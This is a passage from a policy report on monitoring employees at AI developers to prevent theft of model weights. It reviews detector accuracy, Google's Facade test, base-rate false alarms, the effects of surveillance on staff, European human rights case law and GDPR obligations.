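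Even the harder test was easier than monitoring a real workforce, because 30% of its records were attacks, a higher share than any employer would see. That share can be inferred from those three detectors, which were right 30% of the time when they flagged every record. Yu and colleagues also used simulated staff, so their results show that detectors perform poorly when moved from one dataset to another, but do not give a false alarm rate for a real office.

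Flynt looked at a different kind of mistake, blaming the victim. The benchmark simulates 51 days at a company with three insiders. One of them phones a colleague, Chris, tricks him into giving up access to his account, and then logs in as him from an unfamiliar device. Ten language models from early 2026 or before examined the logs. All ten connected the phone call to the strange log-in, but eight still classed Chris as suspicious or a likely threat. The other two identified that Chris's normal sessions continued that day from his usual devices.

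The eight that blamed Chris had the same overall score for their final verdicts, so that score alone would not show a buyer how much they differed in how often they flagged innocent staff. In a quiet period before any attack began, several flagged about 2% of innocent staff, and one flagged 81%, or 39 of 48 people.

### Google's test on its own staff

The best public evidence comes from Google, because it tested Facade on real office activity. Fifteen employees interested in security volunteered to play attackers for two weeks, using the access they already had. They chose from four scenarios, including one in which attackers looked for unpublished AI research, source code and model weights. The volunteers recorded what they did but took nothing out of the company, and investigators matched their reports to 980 events in Facade's data. Everyone else at Google, more than 100,000 full-time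 employees plus temporary staff and contractors, worked as normal.

With a budget of ten audits a day, analysts would have caught three or four of the fifteen attackers. Over a fortnight that is 140 audits, of which roughly 2% to 3% would have found an attacker, even with fifteen active at once. Kantchelian and colleagues also assumed that an analyst always recognises an attacker during an audit. In practice some attackers would talk their way out of suspicion, as Ding did.

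Facade did better on single events, where its highest-ranked attack event was in the top 0.0003% of all activity. But to detect attackers in three of the four scenarios this way, analysts would have to examine one event in 10,000, or thousands a day at Google.

Google's engineers accept the low detection rate to keep the workload manageable. A looser threshold could catch more attackers, but it would take more analysts and money, and analysts who receive too many alerts start to ignore them. The engineers need to detect only one of an attacker's actions, since that starts an investigation that can uncover the rest. They report that within weeks of its launch, Facade found several serious incidents that nobody at Google had suspected.

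The test left out employees who steal sensitive files they use in their own work. Facade cannot catch them because opening those files is normal, and Google relies on other defences for such cases. These employees are the most important insider threat to model weights, because almost everyone who can read the weights at an AI developer does so as part of the job. Facade had been running for about four years when Ding, who also had legitimate access, began his uploads, and there is no public sign that it flagged him.

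### Why most alerts concern innocent people

The number of people a monitoring tool wrongly flags depends on both its false alarm rate and the number of innocent people it monitors. For example, a hypothetical AI developer has 3,000 staff, of whom 3 are malicious in a given year. Its monitoring tool catches 90% of malicious staff and wrongly flags 1% of innocent staff each month, or about 30 people.

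Suppose a tool checks 3,000 people twelve times a year, and three of them are malicious. If it catches 90% of malicious people over the year and wrongly flags 1% of innocent people at each check, it will catch 2.7 malicious people on average and produce about 360 false alarms (2,997 × 0.01 × 12). Only about 7 of every 1,000 alerts will concern a malicious person. Some innocent people will be flagged more than once. If the errors fall at random, the tool will wrongly flag about 340 different people over the year, or more than one in nine.

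This is called the base-rate problem because the result depends on how common the offence is. The table changes one assumption at a time, except in the last two rows, where the employer monitors only the 50 people who can copy the weights.

| Scenario | False alarms a year | Malicious people caught | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 360 | 2.7 | 0.7% |
| Tool catches all 3 malicious people | 360 | 3 | 0.8% |
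| Tool wrongly flags 0.1% a month | 36 | 2.7 | 7% |
| Tool wrongly flags 1% a day | 10,900 | 2.7 | 0.02% |
| 30 malicious people instead of 3 | 356 | 27 | 7% |
| Only 50 people, no more likely to be malicious than others | 6 | 0.045 | 0.7% |
| Only 50 people, one of whom is malicious | 6 | 0.9 | 13% |

Reducing false alarms helps much more than improving detection, which adds little when there are only three people to find. A vendor who quotes a 1% false alarm rate should therefore say whether it applies per month, per day or per event, because a daily rate would produce about 10,500 more alerts a year than a monthly one.

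Monitoring only the 50 people with access to the weights cuts false alarms from 360 to 6 and ends monitoring of the other 2,950 people. If those 50 are no more likely to steal than anyone else, the share of correct alerts stays at 0.7%. The share rises to 13% only if a thief is among them, which is plausible if spies aim for the jobs with the best access. Even then, about six out of seven alerts are wrong. The tool also misses anyone outside the group who steals code or research notes.

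Facade's figures give a similar result. Google's analysts would audit under 0.01% of the workforce each day. At that rate, a company with 3,000 staff would carry out at most about 110 audits a year. If it caught malicious staff as often as in Google's test, it would find fewer than one of the three, and over 99% of the audits would concern innocent people. It would still trouble far fewer people than in the starting example.

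Security teams answer that an alert is only a reason to look, and that a single incident can be catastrophic. Checking 360 alerts a year is about one a day, which a small team can manage, and many will have an obvious explanation. This is a fair defence of using alerts as leads, but not of using them as evidence, for instance by suspending someone because of a high score. In each check, an analyst also goes through a colleague's records, so how much the tool collected matters most for the hundreds of people who did nothing. Whether an employer may legally collect this data depends heavily on these numbers.

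### What monitoring does to staff

Monitoring could also change how many people break the rules. *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules* (Thiel, Bonner and colleagues, 2022) describes two studies, the first a survey of more than 100 employees in the United States, some of whom were monitored by their employers. Monitored employees were substantially more likely to steal office equipment, ignore instructions and work slowly on purpose. That could be because employers monitor places where people already misbehave.

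In the second study, an experiment, the researchers gave another 200 US employees a series of tasks, told half of them that they were under electronic surveillance, and gave everyone a chance to cheat. Those who believed they were under surveillance cheated more. Thiel and colleagues explain that people who feel controlled are less inclined to see their conduct as their own choice, and so feel less responsible for it. The effect was weaker among employees who felt their employer treated them fairly.

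The study measured cheating on a task, so it is better evidence about everyday carelessness and petty dishonesty than about selling model weights. Those also count as insider threats, and nobody has run an experiment on espionage. The study suggests that an employer should not assume monitoring deters misconduct.

Reviews that pool many studies find smaller effects. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) combined 233 measured effects from 70 independent samples, expressing each as a correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one. Electronic monitoring was associated with slightly lower job satisfaction (−0.10), slightly higher stress (0.11) and slightly more counterproductive behaviour, such as theft or deliberate slowness (0.09). It had no relationship with performance (−0.01). The link with counterproductive behaviour is in the same direction as in the experiment by Thiel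 and colleagues, but it is weak.

*A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2023) covers 94 samples with 23,461 workers. It found no evidence that monitoring improves performance, and more stress among monitored workers whatever form the monitoring took. Workers had better attitudes when employers monitored openly and less invasively.

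Bhave (2014), in *The Invisible Eye?*, found that call-centre staff did better work when supervisors used electronic monitoring more often to assess their performance. But call-centre work is easy to measure, and security monitoring gives most staff no feedback, so there is little reason to expect the same benefit from it.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon's CERT division have tried to reduce the motives for harm. *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats* (Moore, Perl and colleagues, 2016) studied incentives that encourage employees to act in the organisation's interest rather than force them to. It focused on how engaged people are in their jobs, how connected they feel to colleagues, and how supported they feel by the organisation. A later article, *Reducing Insider Risk Through Positive Deterrence*, lists practical measures such as flexible working, fair pay,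 help with personal problems and constructive supervision. It argues that these reduce disgruntlement, a common motive for sabotage, theft and espionage.

A good manager might have dealt with the grievance that ByteDance says drove its intern to sabotage, but kindness is unlikely to stop someone who joined a company to spy on it. The evidence for positive incentives is also thin. *Modeling the Influence of Positive Incentives on Insider Threat Risk Reduction* says it rested on three insider incidents and an exploratory survey of organisations. The paper also warns that relying too heavily on coercive measures can make insider threats worse.

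*Positive Deterrence and its Role in Countering Extremist Acts against Organizations* (2021), from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, presents supportive management as a complement to existing controls, not a replacement for monitoring. The university's *Understanding Insider Risk* (2022) still lists monitoring employees' actions and correlating information about them among its best practices for employers.

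## How the European Court of Human Rights tests workplace monitoring

An AI developer that monitors staff in Europe first has to consider Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The European Court of Human Rights has ruled on employers who read messages, hid cameras, tracked company cars and obtained phone records. It asks whether the national courts properly weighed the employee's privacy against the employer's reasons, and it has not prohibited any of these methods in general.

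### How Article 8 reaches private employers

Article 8 restricts interference by a "public authority", which does not include private companies. But the Court holds that states also have "positive obligations" to protect people's private lives from others, including their employers. A state fails in this duty if a company dismisses someone after monitoring them and the national courts uphold the dismissal without properly weighing that person's privacy. The Court explained this for workplace messages in *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017).

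The defendant in Strasbourg is a state, not the employer. The Court reviews the national courts' reasoning and does not normally decide the dispute afresh. It also gives states a wide "margin of appreciation", or latitude, in how they regulate workplace privacy, partly because few have done so. Only six of the 34 countries surveyed for *Bărbulescu* had explicit rules on it. A finding of no violation means that the national courts stayed within their latitude, and courts elsewhere may be stricter.

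When a public employer searches an employee's computer, the state itself is intruding. Eubelius' *Dismissal for private use of work computer* points out that this is true of SNCF, the French national railway, because it counts as a public authority. Frontier AI developers are private companies, so the reasoning in *Bărbulescu* applies to them instead.

Article 8 covers working life because people form many of their relationships at work. It still applies when staff are told they are being monitored. In *Antović and Mirković v. Montenegro* (2017), summarised in *López Ribalda and Others v. Spain* (2019), the Court held that a university interfered with lecturers' private life by openly filming them while they taught, keeping the recordings for a month and letting the dean view them.

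### The messages of a Romanian sales engineer

Bogdan Bărbulescu worked for a private company in Bucharest. At its request, he set up a Yahoo Messenger account to answer customers. Company rules banned personal use of its computers but did not mention monitoring of messages. In early July 2007, the company announced in a notice to staff that it had dismissed a colleague, partly for private use of the internet and telephone, and that it would monitor misconduct. Bărbulescu signed the notice between 3 and 13 July. The company began recording his messages on 5 July, possibly before he signed.

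On 13 July the company summoned him, showed him charts indicating that he had used the internet more than his colleagues, and asked for an explanation. He replied that he had used Messenger only for work. Fifty minutes after summoning him, it confronted him with a 45-page transcript of messages to his brother and his fiancée, some of them intimate. The company dismissed him, and the Romanian courts upheld the dismissal.

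In January 2016 a chamber of seven judges found no violation, by six votes to one. The Grand Chamber, a panel of 17 judges that rehears important cases, later found a violation by eleven votes to six. It ordered Romania to pay Bărbulescu €1,365 in costs but awarded him no damages.

The Grand Chamber listed six factors that national courts should weigh when an employer monitors communications. It found that the Romanian courts had not properly examined them.

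1. **Advance notice.** The employer should tell staff before it starts that it may monitor their communications, and be clear about the kind of monitoring. Bărbulescu knew about the ban on personal use, but it did not appear that anyone had warned him that the company might read his messages.
2. **Extent of the intrusion.** It matters whether the employer records traffic or reads content, whether it covers all messages or some, how long it continues and how many people see the results. The company recorded all of Bărbulescu's messages during the monitoring period and printed them out.
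3. **The employer's reasons.** The employer needs a legitimate reason, and a weightier one for reading content. One Romanian court had mentioned damage to computer systems, illegal activity online and the disclosure of trade secrets. The Grand Chamber called these risks "theoretical", because nothing suggested that Bărbulescu had exposed the company to any of them.
4. **Milder alternatives.** National courts should ask whether the employer could have achieved its aim without reading the full content. The Romanian courts had not done so sufficiently.
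5. **Consequences for the employee.** These include any punishment, and whether the employer used the results only for the aim it had declared. Bărbulescu received the most severe disciplinary sanction, dismissal.
6. **Safeguards.** Intrusive monitoring requires protection against abuse. In particular, the employer should not be able to read messages unless it has warned the employee that it might. The Romanian courts never established when the company had first opened the transcript.

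An employee must also be able to ask a court to check how the employer met these criteria.

The Court treats the monitoring of content more strictly because reading it is by nature much more invasive. In Bărbulescu's case, a record of traffic would have shown the company which accounts he wrote to, when and how often. That would probably have disproved his claim about customers, since neither his brother nor his fiancée was one. The transcript also revealed what he had told them, which had no bearing on whether he had broken the rule, and it exposed two people who did not work there. The Romanian government argued that he need not have filed the full transcript in court, because the account names or a few extracts would have been enough. His employer arguably did not need the full transcript either. An AI developer therefore needs stronger reasons for data loss prevention software, which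 inspects content, than for an access log.

Six judges dissented, arguing that the ban and the notice gave Bărbulescu good reason to expect monitoring, that the monitoring was short, and that the Romanian courts could count his false explanation against him. They also objected that the majority looked only at the labour courts, although he could have complained to the data protection authority or sued for damages. The outcome depended heavily on weak reasoning in two Romanian courts. The European Court might have accepted better-reasoned judgments upholding the same dismissal. Two years later, Spain won a case on more secretive monitoring, largely because its courts had weighed the competing interests.

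### Hidden cameras in a Spanish supermarket

In 2009 the manager of a supermarket near Barcelona found that stock and sales did not match. He identified losses of about €82,000 from February to June, with the monthly figure rising from €7,780 to €24,614. On 15 June he installed visible cameras at the entrances and exits, and hidden ones pointed at the checkouts. He told staff only about the visible cameras, although Spanish law required notice of both.

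Over ten days, the hidden cameras showed cashiers letting customers and colleagues leave with unpaid goods, often by scanning items and then cancelling the sale. The supermarket dismissed fourteen people, five of whom took their cases to the Court. A chamber found a violation in 2018, but the Grand Chamber found none in October 2019, by fourteen votes to three.

In *López Ribalda and Others v. Spain*, the Grand Chamber applied the *Bărbulescu* factors to hidden cameras in a supermarket and accepted the Spanish courts' view that the intrusion was limited. The cameras covered the checkouts, where the thefts probably took place, and the manager stopped filming once he had identified the culprits. Only he, the company's legal representative and a union representative watched the footage before the staff learned of it. The cashiers also worked in public view. The Court said employees can expect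 a very high degree of privacy in toilets and cloakrooms, a high degree in closed areas such as offices, and much less in places open to colleagues or the public. An AI developer would therefore find it harder to justify a hidden camera in a researcher's office than the supermarket did at its checkouts.

The missing notice was the main difficulty. The Spanish courts had treated it as irrelevant, but the Grand Chamber considered notice one factor among several and said that the other protections matter more when it is missing. Only an overriding need to protect significant public or private interests could justify the lack of notice. The Grand Chamber found that the reasonable suspicion of serious misconduct and the size of the losses were enough justification, especially since several employees seemed to be acting together and warning any of them might have defeated the purpose of the monitoring.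 It refused to accept that "the slightest suspicion" of wrongdoing would justify hidden cameras. It also noted that the employees could have complained to the Spanish data protection agency about the missing notice or sued for damages, but had done neither.

The three dissenting judges, De Gaetano, Yudkivska and Grozev, started from Spanish law, which guaranteed notice and allowed no exceptions. In their view, courts that ignored the one specific safeguard in that law could not have struck a fair balance. They thought a warning about the cameras would have been enough to stop the thefts, and that the supermarket should have gone to the police to find the thieves, since the police have the powers and duties for that job. They also feared that employers would invent a suspicion to justify surveillance they had already carried out, so they wanted a third party to verify the suspicion.

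The majority and the dissenting judges agreed that covert monitoring can sometimes be justified, but disagreed about whether review by a court afterwards is enough. The majority's position is the law, but an AI developer could meet much of the dissenting judges' concern with little effort by writing down its grounds for covert monitoring and having someone outside the security team approve them before the monitoring starts.

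The Grand Chamber relied on an earlier German case, *Köpke v. Germany* (2010). A supermarket suspected two employees of manipulating the accounts in its drinks department and hired a detective agency to film them secretly for two weeks. The supermarket dismissed Karin Köpke for taking about €100 from the tills during that time. The Court rejected her complaint because the employer had a substantiated suspicion, had filmed only the area around the cash desk and had no equally effective alternative. The three dissenters in the Spanish case thought the comparison was too favourable to the Spanish employer, which had filmed every cashier all day.

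In *Köpke* the Court also warned that it might strike the balance differently in future as technology made greater intrusions possible. That warning covers developments like behaviour analytics, which can combine years of records from every system an employee uses, whereas a camera above a till records one place for a fortnight.

The Court has no rule that automatically excludes evidence from monitoring that breached Article 8. In López Ribalda and Others v. Spain, the Grand Chamber held unanimously that the use of video footage had not made the proceedings unfair, since the employees could challenge it and the courts had other evidence, including till receipts. National law may be stricter.

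### Private labels, company cars and phone records

An employee cannot make a work computer's whole disk private by labelling it. In *Libert v. France* (2018), SNCF had dismissed an employee after finding 1,562 pornographic images on his work computer while he was away. He had renamed the data disk "personal data". The French courts presumed that files on a work computer were professional unless the employee had identified them as personal, and held that his label did not do so. The European Court of Human Rights found no violation. According to the BBC's *Porn on computer*, French law allowed SNCF to open properly marked personal files only in his presence or after telling him.

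Open monitoring can be lawful without the employer first suspecting anyone. *Florindo de Almeida Vasconcelos Gramaxo v. Portugal* (2022) concerned a medical representative whose employer had put a GPS device in his company car. LawInside's *Un licenciement fondé sur les données GPS conforme à la CEDH ?* reports that the employer had told staff about the devices and their purposes, and that it dismissed him for declaring false mileage. The Court found no violation. This was its first ruling on location tracking at work, according to IOE's *Decision on the use of data collected by the GPS system*.

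A more recent judgment shows how the same kind of data can cause legal problems when the employer uses it for a new purpose. In *Guyvan v. Ukraine* (2025), a company paid for an employee's mobile phone and let him make private calls if he reimbursed the cost. His bills showed charges for use abroad on days when the attendance register recorded him as at work. The company asked the phone operator for details of those calls and messages over 13 months, and received the times, durations, countries and numbers, but not the content. It later dismissed him for absence.

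Ukrainian courts at three levels held that this was not his personal data, but the Strasbourg judges unanimously disagreed. The company was entitled to billing records to work out who should pay for which calls, but it had used them for an unrelated purpose, to find out where he was. It had also collected the numbers he had been in touch with, which it did not need to locate him or check his attendance. Because the Ukrainian courts had never applied the *Bărbulescu* factors, Ukraine had violated Article 8. The judgment became final in February 2026.

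*Guyvan* is the closest of these cases to the work of insider threat teams. It concerned records without content, and it resembles the comparison of badge and laptop locations that might have exposed Linwei Ding at Google. The Court did not rule out such comparisons, but a developer that collects laptop network addresses to block hackers, and later uses them to check who was in the office, would have to justify the new use. It should also compare only the fields it needs, such as the country and the date.

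### Logging every read of a weights file

Suppose a developer keeps an access log for the file containing its model weights. A small security team can read the log, and the developer has given written notice of it to everyone with access to the file. The Court has not considered a log like this, but the table shows whether each *Bărbulescu* factor would probably favor the developer or its employees.

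| Factor | The weights log | What would weaken the employer's case |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | The developer can describe the log fully, because it works just as well when staff know about it | Announcing it after it has started |
| Extent of the intrusion | One file, no messages, and only the people who open it | Joining it to badge records or log-in times, or opening it to line managers |
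| The employer's reasons | Protecting a file that is very expensive to produce and impossible to recall | Giving theft as the reason while checking productivity |
| Milder alternatives | Few, since a log without accounts could not trace a copy | Showing names in routine reports when codes would do |
| Consequences for the employee | None for most people, but serious if an entry leads to dismissal | Dismissing someone because of a log entry alone |
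| Safeguards | A deletion date, a short list of readers, a record of who reads the log, and a way to complain | Keeping entries indefinitely |

The employer's reasons are the least certain factor. In *Bărbulescu* the Court dismissed the protection of trade secrets as a theoretical reason, and it might view a developer's reasons the same way, since no employee is publicly known to have stolen a frontier model's weights. But the Romanian company was reading one man's private messages when nothing suggested that he had leaked anything. The Court requires stronger reasons for more intrusive monitoring, and a log of who opened one file is fairly unintrusive. The GPS case also favours the developer, because the Court accepted open tracking of company cars, which records much more about a person than the log would.

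Dismissing someone over a log entry requires more care, because the entry identifies only an account, which may have been stolen. An investigator should find out who was using the account before the developer punishes anyone. A developer that skips this step could still lose a dismissal case, even if the log satisfies every other factor.

### Whether the scale of harm can replace suspicion

The log is an easy case because it intrudes so little. It is much harder to say whether the possible harm from stolen weights would justify more intrusive monitoring, such as reading messages or secretly analysing behaviour, when the developer has no sign of wrongdoing. The Court has not ruled on this question.

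The developer's best argument begins with timing, because monitoring that starts only after a theft may be too late. Both supermarkets could wait for losses to appear before looking for the thief. The Spanish one had lost stock worth tens of thousands of euros, but both could still prevent further thefts. A thief needs to copy a model's weights only once, and nobody can get the copy back, so the damage may be complete by the time there is evidence for a reasonable suspicion. The harm could also extend far beyond the company if a hostile government or criminals obtained a dangerous model. The Grand Chamber left room for this argument when it referred to significant public interests as well as private ones, and Article 8 itself lists national security and public safety among the grounds for interference. The Spanish supermarket also filmed everyone at the checkouts without suspecting particular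 cashiers.

In *Wretlund v. Sweden* (2004), a partial precedent, the Court rejected a nuclear plant employee's complaint about compulsory drug tests. Dangerous work can evidently justify checks on staff whom nobody suspects. But drug tests are occasional and narrow, whereas behavioural monitoring is continuous and can reveal almost anything. In *Bărbulescu* the Court cited *Wretlund* only to show that employers and staff settle much of their relationship by agreement, so *Wretlund* is weak support for secret monitoring.

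In both hidden-camera cases, the employer already had signs of theft before it started filming. In the Spanish case the suspicion did not point to one person, but stock was missing and the cameras watched the checkouts, where the thefts had probably taken place. A developer that relies only on the scale of harm can show only a possible risk, the kind the Court called theoretical in *Bărbulescu*. Arguing from the scale of harm also sets no limit on who can be monitored. If the value of the model weights justifies reading a researcher's work messages, it also justifies reading those of a cleaner who could let a thief in, and perhaps their private messages too, because the harm would be the same in every case. The Court also requires adequate safeguards whatever the extent or duration of the monitoring.

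The size of a harm does not show that a particular measure would prevent it. The yearly benefit of extra monitoring is roughly the harm, multiplied by the chance of an attempted theft that year, multiplied by the share of attempts that only the extra monitoring would stop. With invented figures of €10 billion for the harm, 1% for the chance and 5% for the share, the benefit is €5 million a year. If the developer first limits how fast data can leave its network and requires a second person to approve any copy, the share might fall to 0.5% and the benefit to €500,000. The Court does not do this calculation, but its question about less intrusive alternatives also makes extra monitoring harder to justify when other safeguards would work. A developer with weak access controls could not justify monitoring by citing a risk that better controls would have removed.

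A large enough harm can make even a small improvement worthwhile, so the arithmetic does not settle the matter against developers. A developer could probably use the argument from scale to defend openly and closely monitoring what the few people with access to the weights do with them, including at night or from abroad. The argument is much weaker as a defence of reading the whole workforce's messages, because almost none of the people affected could copy the weights if they tried.

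Covert monitoring still seems to require some concrete sign of wrongdoing. An unexplained attempt to copy part of the model weights, or a tip that an employee is offering them for sale, would be a reason to investigate before any loss. The Court has not said how strong the sign must be when the possible harm is this large, and a national court might reasonably accept weaker evidence than the Spanish supermarket had.

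## What the GDPR requires before an employer monitors staff

Under the GDPR, an employer must be able to justify monitoring before it starts, and a regulator can demand that justification even if the employer has never disciplined anyone. The European Court of Human Rights usually judges monitoring years later, often because an employee has lost a job over it.

The fullest official guidance is an opinion on data processing at work, adopted in June 2017 by the Article 29 Working Party, the body of EU data protection authorities that the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) later replaced. The opinion interpreted the directive that the GDPR was about to replace, but it also addressed the GDPR. The EDPB has not issued its own employment guidelines, and its *Work Programme 2026–2027* (2026) lists none, so for now security teams have to rely on the 2017 opinion, which predates Google's Facade.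 The programme does list guidelines on telemetry and diagnostic data, which could cover endpoint detection.

### Choosing a legal basis

Every use of personal data needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6 of the GDPR. Consent is one of them, but it counts only if a person gives it freely. The Working Party concluded that employees almost never can, because they depend on the employer and may suffer for refusing. A monitoring clause in a signed employment contract is therefore unlikely to count as consent. The Working Party accepted consent only where employees face no consequences whether they agree or refuse. Google's test of Facade, in which fifteen employees volunteered to play attackers, might qualify. People can also withdraw consent, so an employee planning to steal data could opt out of monitoring first.

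Two other legal bases justify little of this monitoring. An employer can rely on the employment contract to process bank details for wages, but it doesn't need to record which files an employee opens to perform that contract. A legal duty justifies the processing it requires, though whether security legislation imposes such a duty on AI developers is a separate question. Most insider threat monitoring therefore depends on legitimate interest. PPC Land's *EDPB's damning digest* sets out the three conditions for relying on it, all of which the employer must meet.

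1. The employer pursues a legitimate interest. Protecting trade secrets or model weights should qualify, as long as the threat is real and present rather than speculative.
2. The processing is necessary for that interest, and no less intrusive alternative exists.
3. The interests and rights of the people affected do not override the employer's interest.

Most organisations in the cases PPC Land describes failed on the third condition. The balance depends on how much the data reveal, what staff can reasonably expect, and what may happen to someone the tool flags. Error rates matter because a tool that flags hundreds of innocent people to find two or three thieves harms staff far more than a log of the few people who can copy the weights.

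Recital 49, a passage in the GDPR's explanatory preamble, helps an employer meet the first condition. It recognises a legitimate interest in processing that is strictly necessary and proportionate for network and information security, such as preventing unauthorised access and stopping malicious code. The recital fits endpoint detection that looks for malicious software well, but it does not fit software that looks for staff who may be about to resign. Because the processing must be strictly necessary and proportionate, the employer still has to meet the other two conditions. The recital defines security in terms of personal data and the services around it, so it suits a customer database better than a file of model weights. A developer can still rely on its ordinary commercial interest in protecting the weights.

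The EDPB warned in its 2024 draft guidelines on legitimate interest that some security measures involve extensive analysis of the content and metadata of communications, which affects the balance, according to a National Law Review article. The Board adopted the final guidelines on 10 November 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert.

An employee can also object under Article 21 to monitoring based on legitimate interest, for reasons particular to their own situation. The employer must then stop processing that person's data unless it shows compelling grounds to continue. It could probably show such grounds for a log of who reads the model weights, but would find this harder for a system that scores a new parent's working hours.

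### Blocking before recording

The Working Party read the necessity condition strictly. It said that prevention should carry much more weight than detection, and that an employer who can prevent misuse has no general right to monitor for it. For example, a company that can block certain websites should do that instead of continuously recording what staff do online.

A company can prevent a theft like Linwei Ding's without reading anybody's files by stopping work laptops from uploading to personal storage accounts. But engineers need some outside services, and no network setting stops a person from photographing a screen. The Working Party's preference for blocking rules out monitoring only where blocking would work about as well.

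The Working Party's opinion applied the principle to several tools that insider threat teams use, including an appliance that decrypts staff web traffic, scans it for threats and encrypts it again. It considered it disproportionate to record everything employees do online with such an appliance. It recommended setting the appliance to block suspicious traffic and send the user to a page where they can ask for a review. If the company really needs logs, the appliance should store them only when it signals an incident. The Working Party also told employers to consider leaving private webmail, banking and health websites unscanned, and suggested offering staff a separate, unmonitored connection.

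The Working Party wanted employers that scan outgoing email with data loss prevention software to tell staff the rules the software uses to flag messages. It also wanted the software to warn the sender before a flagged message leaves, so that the sender can cancel it. The warning helps prevent careless mistakes, such as a mistyped address, but a spy learns from it which wording or file type to avoid next time. A developer could reasonably show the warning for ordinary confidential documents and silently block any transfer of model weights, explaining in its policy that it does so.

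The Working Party objected most strongly to software that logs keystrokes and mouse movements or captures the screens of people working from home. It called this disproportionate and thought an employer "very unlikely" to have a legal ground for it. The opinion concerned routine recording, so an employer may still be able to argue for recording one suspect's work device for a few days.

### Keeping to one purpose

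Purpose limitation means that an employer must collect data for a specified purpose and may not reuse it for an incompatible one. The Working Party gives an example close to the case of model weights, in which an employer logs who enters and leaves a server room so that it can find out who had access if equipment or data go missing. With proper notice, that can be a legitimate interest. The employer cannot justify continuously recording entry and exit times if it also uses them to evaluate performance.

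Under Article 6, an employer deciding whether a new purpose is compatible with the original one must consider the link between the two, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data are, the consequences for the people concerned, and the safeguards. By this test, a developer can use its log of access to model weights to investigate a suspected theft, but would struggle to justify using it to trace a journalist's source or rank engineers by output.

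Data minimisation limits how much data an employer may collect. Article 5, quoted in a judgment published by Lexploria, requires data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary". A team has to apply this to each field it collects. To detect someone copying weights, it needs the access log and the volume of data, but not the title of every web page the person visited that day. The Working Party also suggested sampling instead of continuous monitoring, and excluding private files and communications altogether.

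### Sensitive data collected by accident

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing special category data, which includes information on health, religion, sexual orientation, political opinions and trade union membership, unless one of a few exceptions applies. Legitimate interest is not one of them. An employer that monitors staff broadly will collect such data unintentionally, for example when an engineer books a clinic appointment or emails a union representative.

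In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court of Justice held that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at the time, the prohibition on processing sensitive data covers the whole set if it contains even one sensitive item. The case concerned Facebook users, but the reasoning creates difficulties for continuous screen recording, which captures a clinic's web page and a spreadsheet alike. An access log for one file store rarely has this problem. The safest approach is to exclude certain websites and mailboxes before the software records anything, because deleting the data later does not undo the processing.

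There are exceptions for duties and rights under employment law, and for legal claims. They may cover a particular message that an employer needs as evidence in a dispute, but they are a poor basis for collecting everyone's messages in case a dispute arises.

### Notice, secrecy and deletion

Article 13 requires an employer to tell staff, when it collects their data, its purposes and legal basis, who receives the data, how long it keeps the data and whether it sends any outside the EU. The Working Party added that staff should know who can open suspicious log data and when, and how to keep their private activity from being recorded. It recommended involving a representative sample of employees in judging whether monitoring is necessary, because the IT staff who usually write such policies concentrate on security. It also advised reviewing the policy at least once a year to see whether the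 monitoring achieves its aim and whether a less intrusive method would now work.

Vague notices are especially risky now because, according to the EDPB, national regulators chose transparency for their coordinated enforcement in 2026.

Covert monitoring is harder to justify under the GDPR than under the case law of the European Court of Human Rights. The duty to inform in Article 13 has no exception for employers that suspect theft. Article 23 allows national legislation to restrict that duty, for instance to investigate crime or protect the rights of others. A developer that wants to monitor a suspect secretly therefore needs national law that permits the secrecy, as well as the "reasonable suspicion" that satisfied the Court in the Spanish supermarket case.

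The GDPR sets no general deadline for deleting logs. The employer must choose a period, explain it and keep to it. A developer could cite Ding's case to defend keeping transfer records for a year, but it should delete the related alert reports sooner if an analyst finds an innocent explanation.

A June 2026 judgment shows the danger of keeping records of suspicion. Bulgarian police arrested an officer over a violent robbery and released him after 24 hours. The victims did not recognise him, and investigators found none of his fingerprints on their belongings. The interior ministry kept the information in his personnel file, and he was repeatedly turned down for higher posts, according to ICTRecht's *Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026). In *Darashev* (C-312/24), the Court of Justice held that his status as a suspect was data about criminal offences, which Article 10 protects, even though nobody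 had established that he committed an offence. The CJEU's *Monthly Case Law Digest June 2026* (2026) explains that an employer may keep such data to meet a legal obligation that is clear, foreseeable and proportionate.

A private AI developer cannot rely on police legislation. It is unclear whether an internal note that someone "may have stolen files" also counts as data about an offence when no authority has investigated. But a developer whose monitoring tool often raises false alerts could easily build up such notes on innocent employees, and it would have trouble explaining why it still needed them.

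### The impact assessment

An employer must carry out an impact assessment under Article 35 before starting monitoring that is likely to create a high risk for staff. The Working Party's example of high risk was systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions significantly affecting them. Behaviour analytics that scores every employee and is used in investigations fits that description closely. A log of one file store might not, but the Working Party recommended an assessment as good practice before introducing any monitoring technology.

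A data protection impact assessment must describe the processing and its purposes, test whether it is necessary and proportionate, identify the risks to staff, and set out measures to reduce them. Where appropriate, the employer must also seek the views of staff or their representatives. A thorough assessment of behaviour analytics would state how many people the tool is likely to flag wrongly, what an analyst sees on opening an alert, and which access controls the developer has already tried. Writing the assessment after buying a tool defeats the purpose, since it may show that the employer should have bought something else.

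If the remaining risk is high, Article 36 requires the employer to consult the regulator before it begins. The regulator normally has eight weeks to give written advice and may take six more in complex cases. A security team that wants to respond to a new threat within days therefore has reason to complete the assessment for its main tools in advance. The EDPB plans standard templates for impact assessments and legitimate interest assessments.

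### What national rules and works agreements can add

Article 88 of the GDPR lets member states adopt more specific rules on employee data through legislation or collective agreements. Those rules must include suitable safeguards for employees' dignity, interests and fundamental rights, with particular attention to transparency, transfers within a group of companies, and monitoring systems. Two Court of Justice rulings have narrowed what Article 88 allows.

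The first, C-34/21 (2023), concerned live-streamed school lessons in the German state of Hesse during the pandemic. Instead of asking teachers for consent, the authorities relied on a state law that allowed employers to process staff data where the employment relationship required it. The Court held that a rule is not "more specific" if it merely repeats the GDPR's general conditions. A national court must disregard a rule that lacks the safeguards Article 88 requires, unless the rule meets the GDPR's separate requirements for a legal basis in national law. An employer therefore cannot assume that a general national provision on staff data authorises its monitoring.

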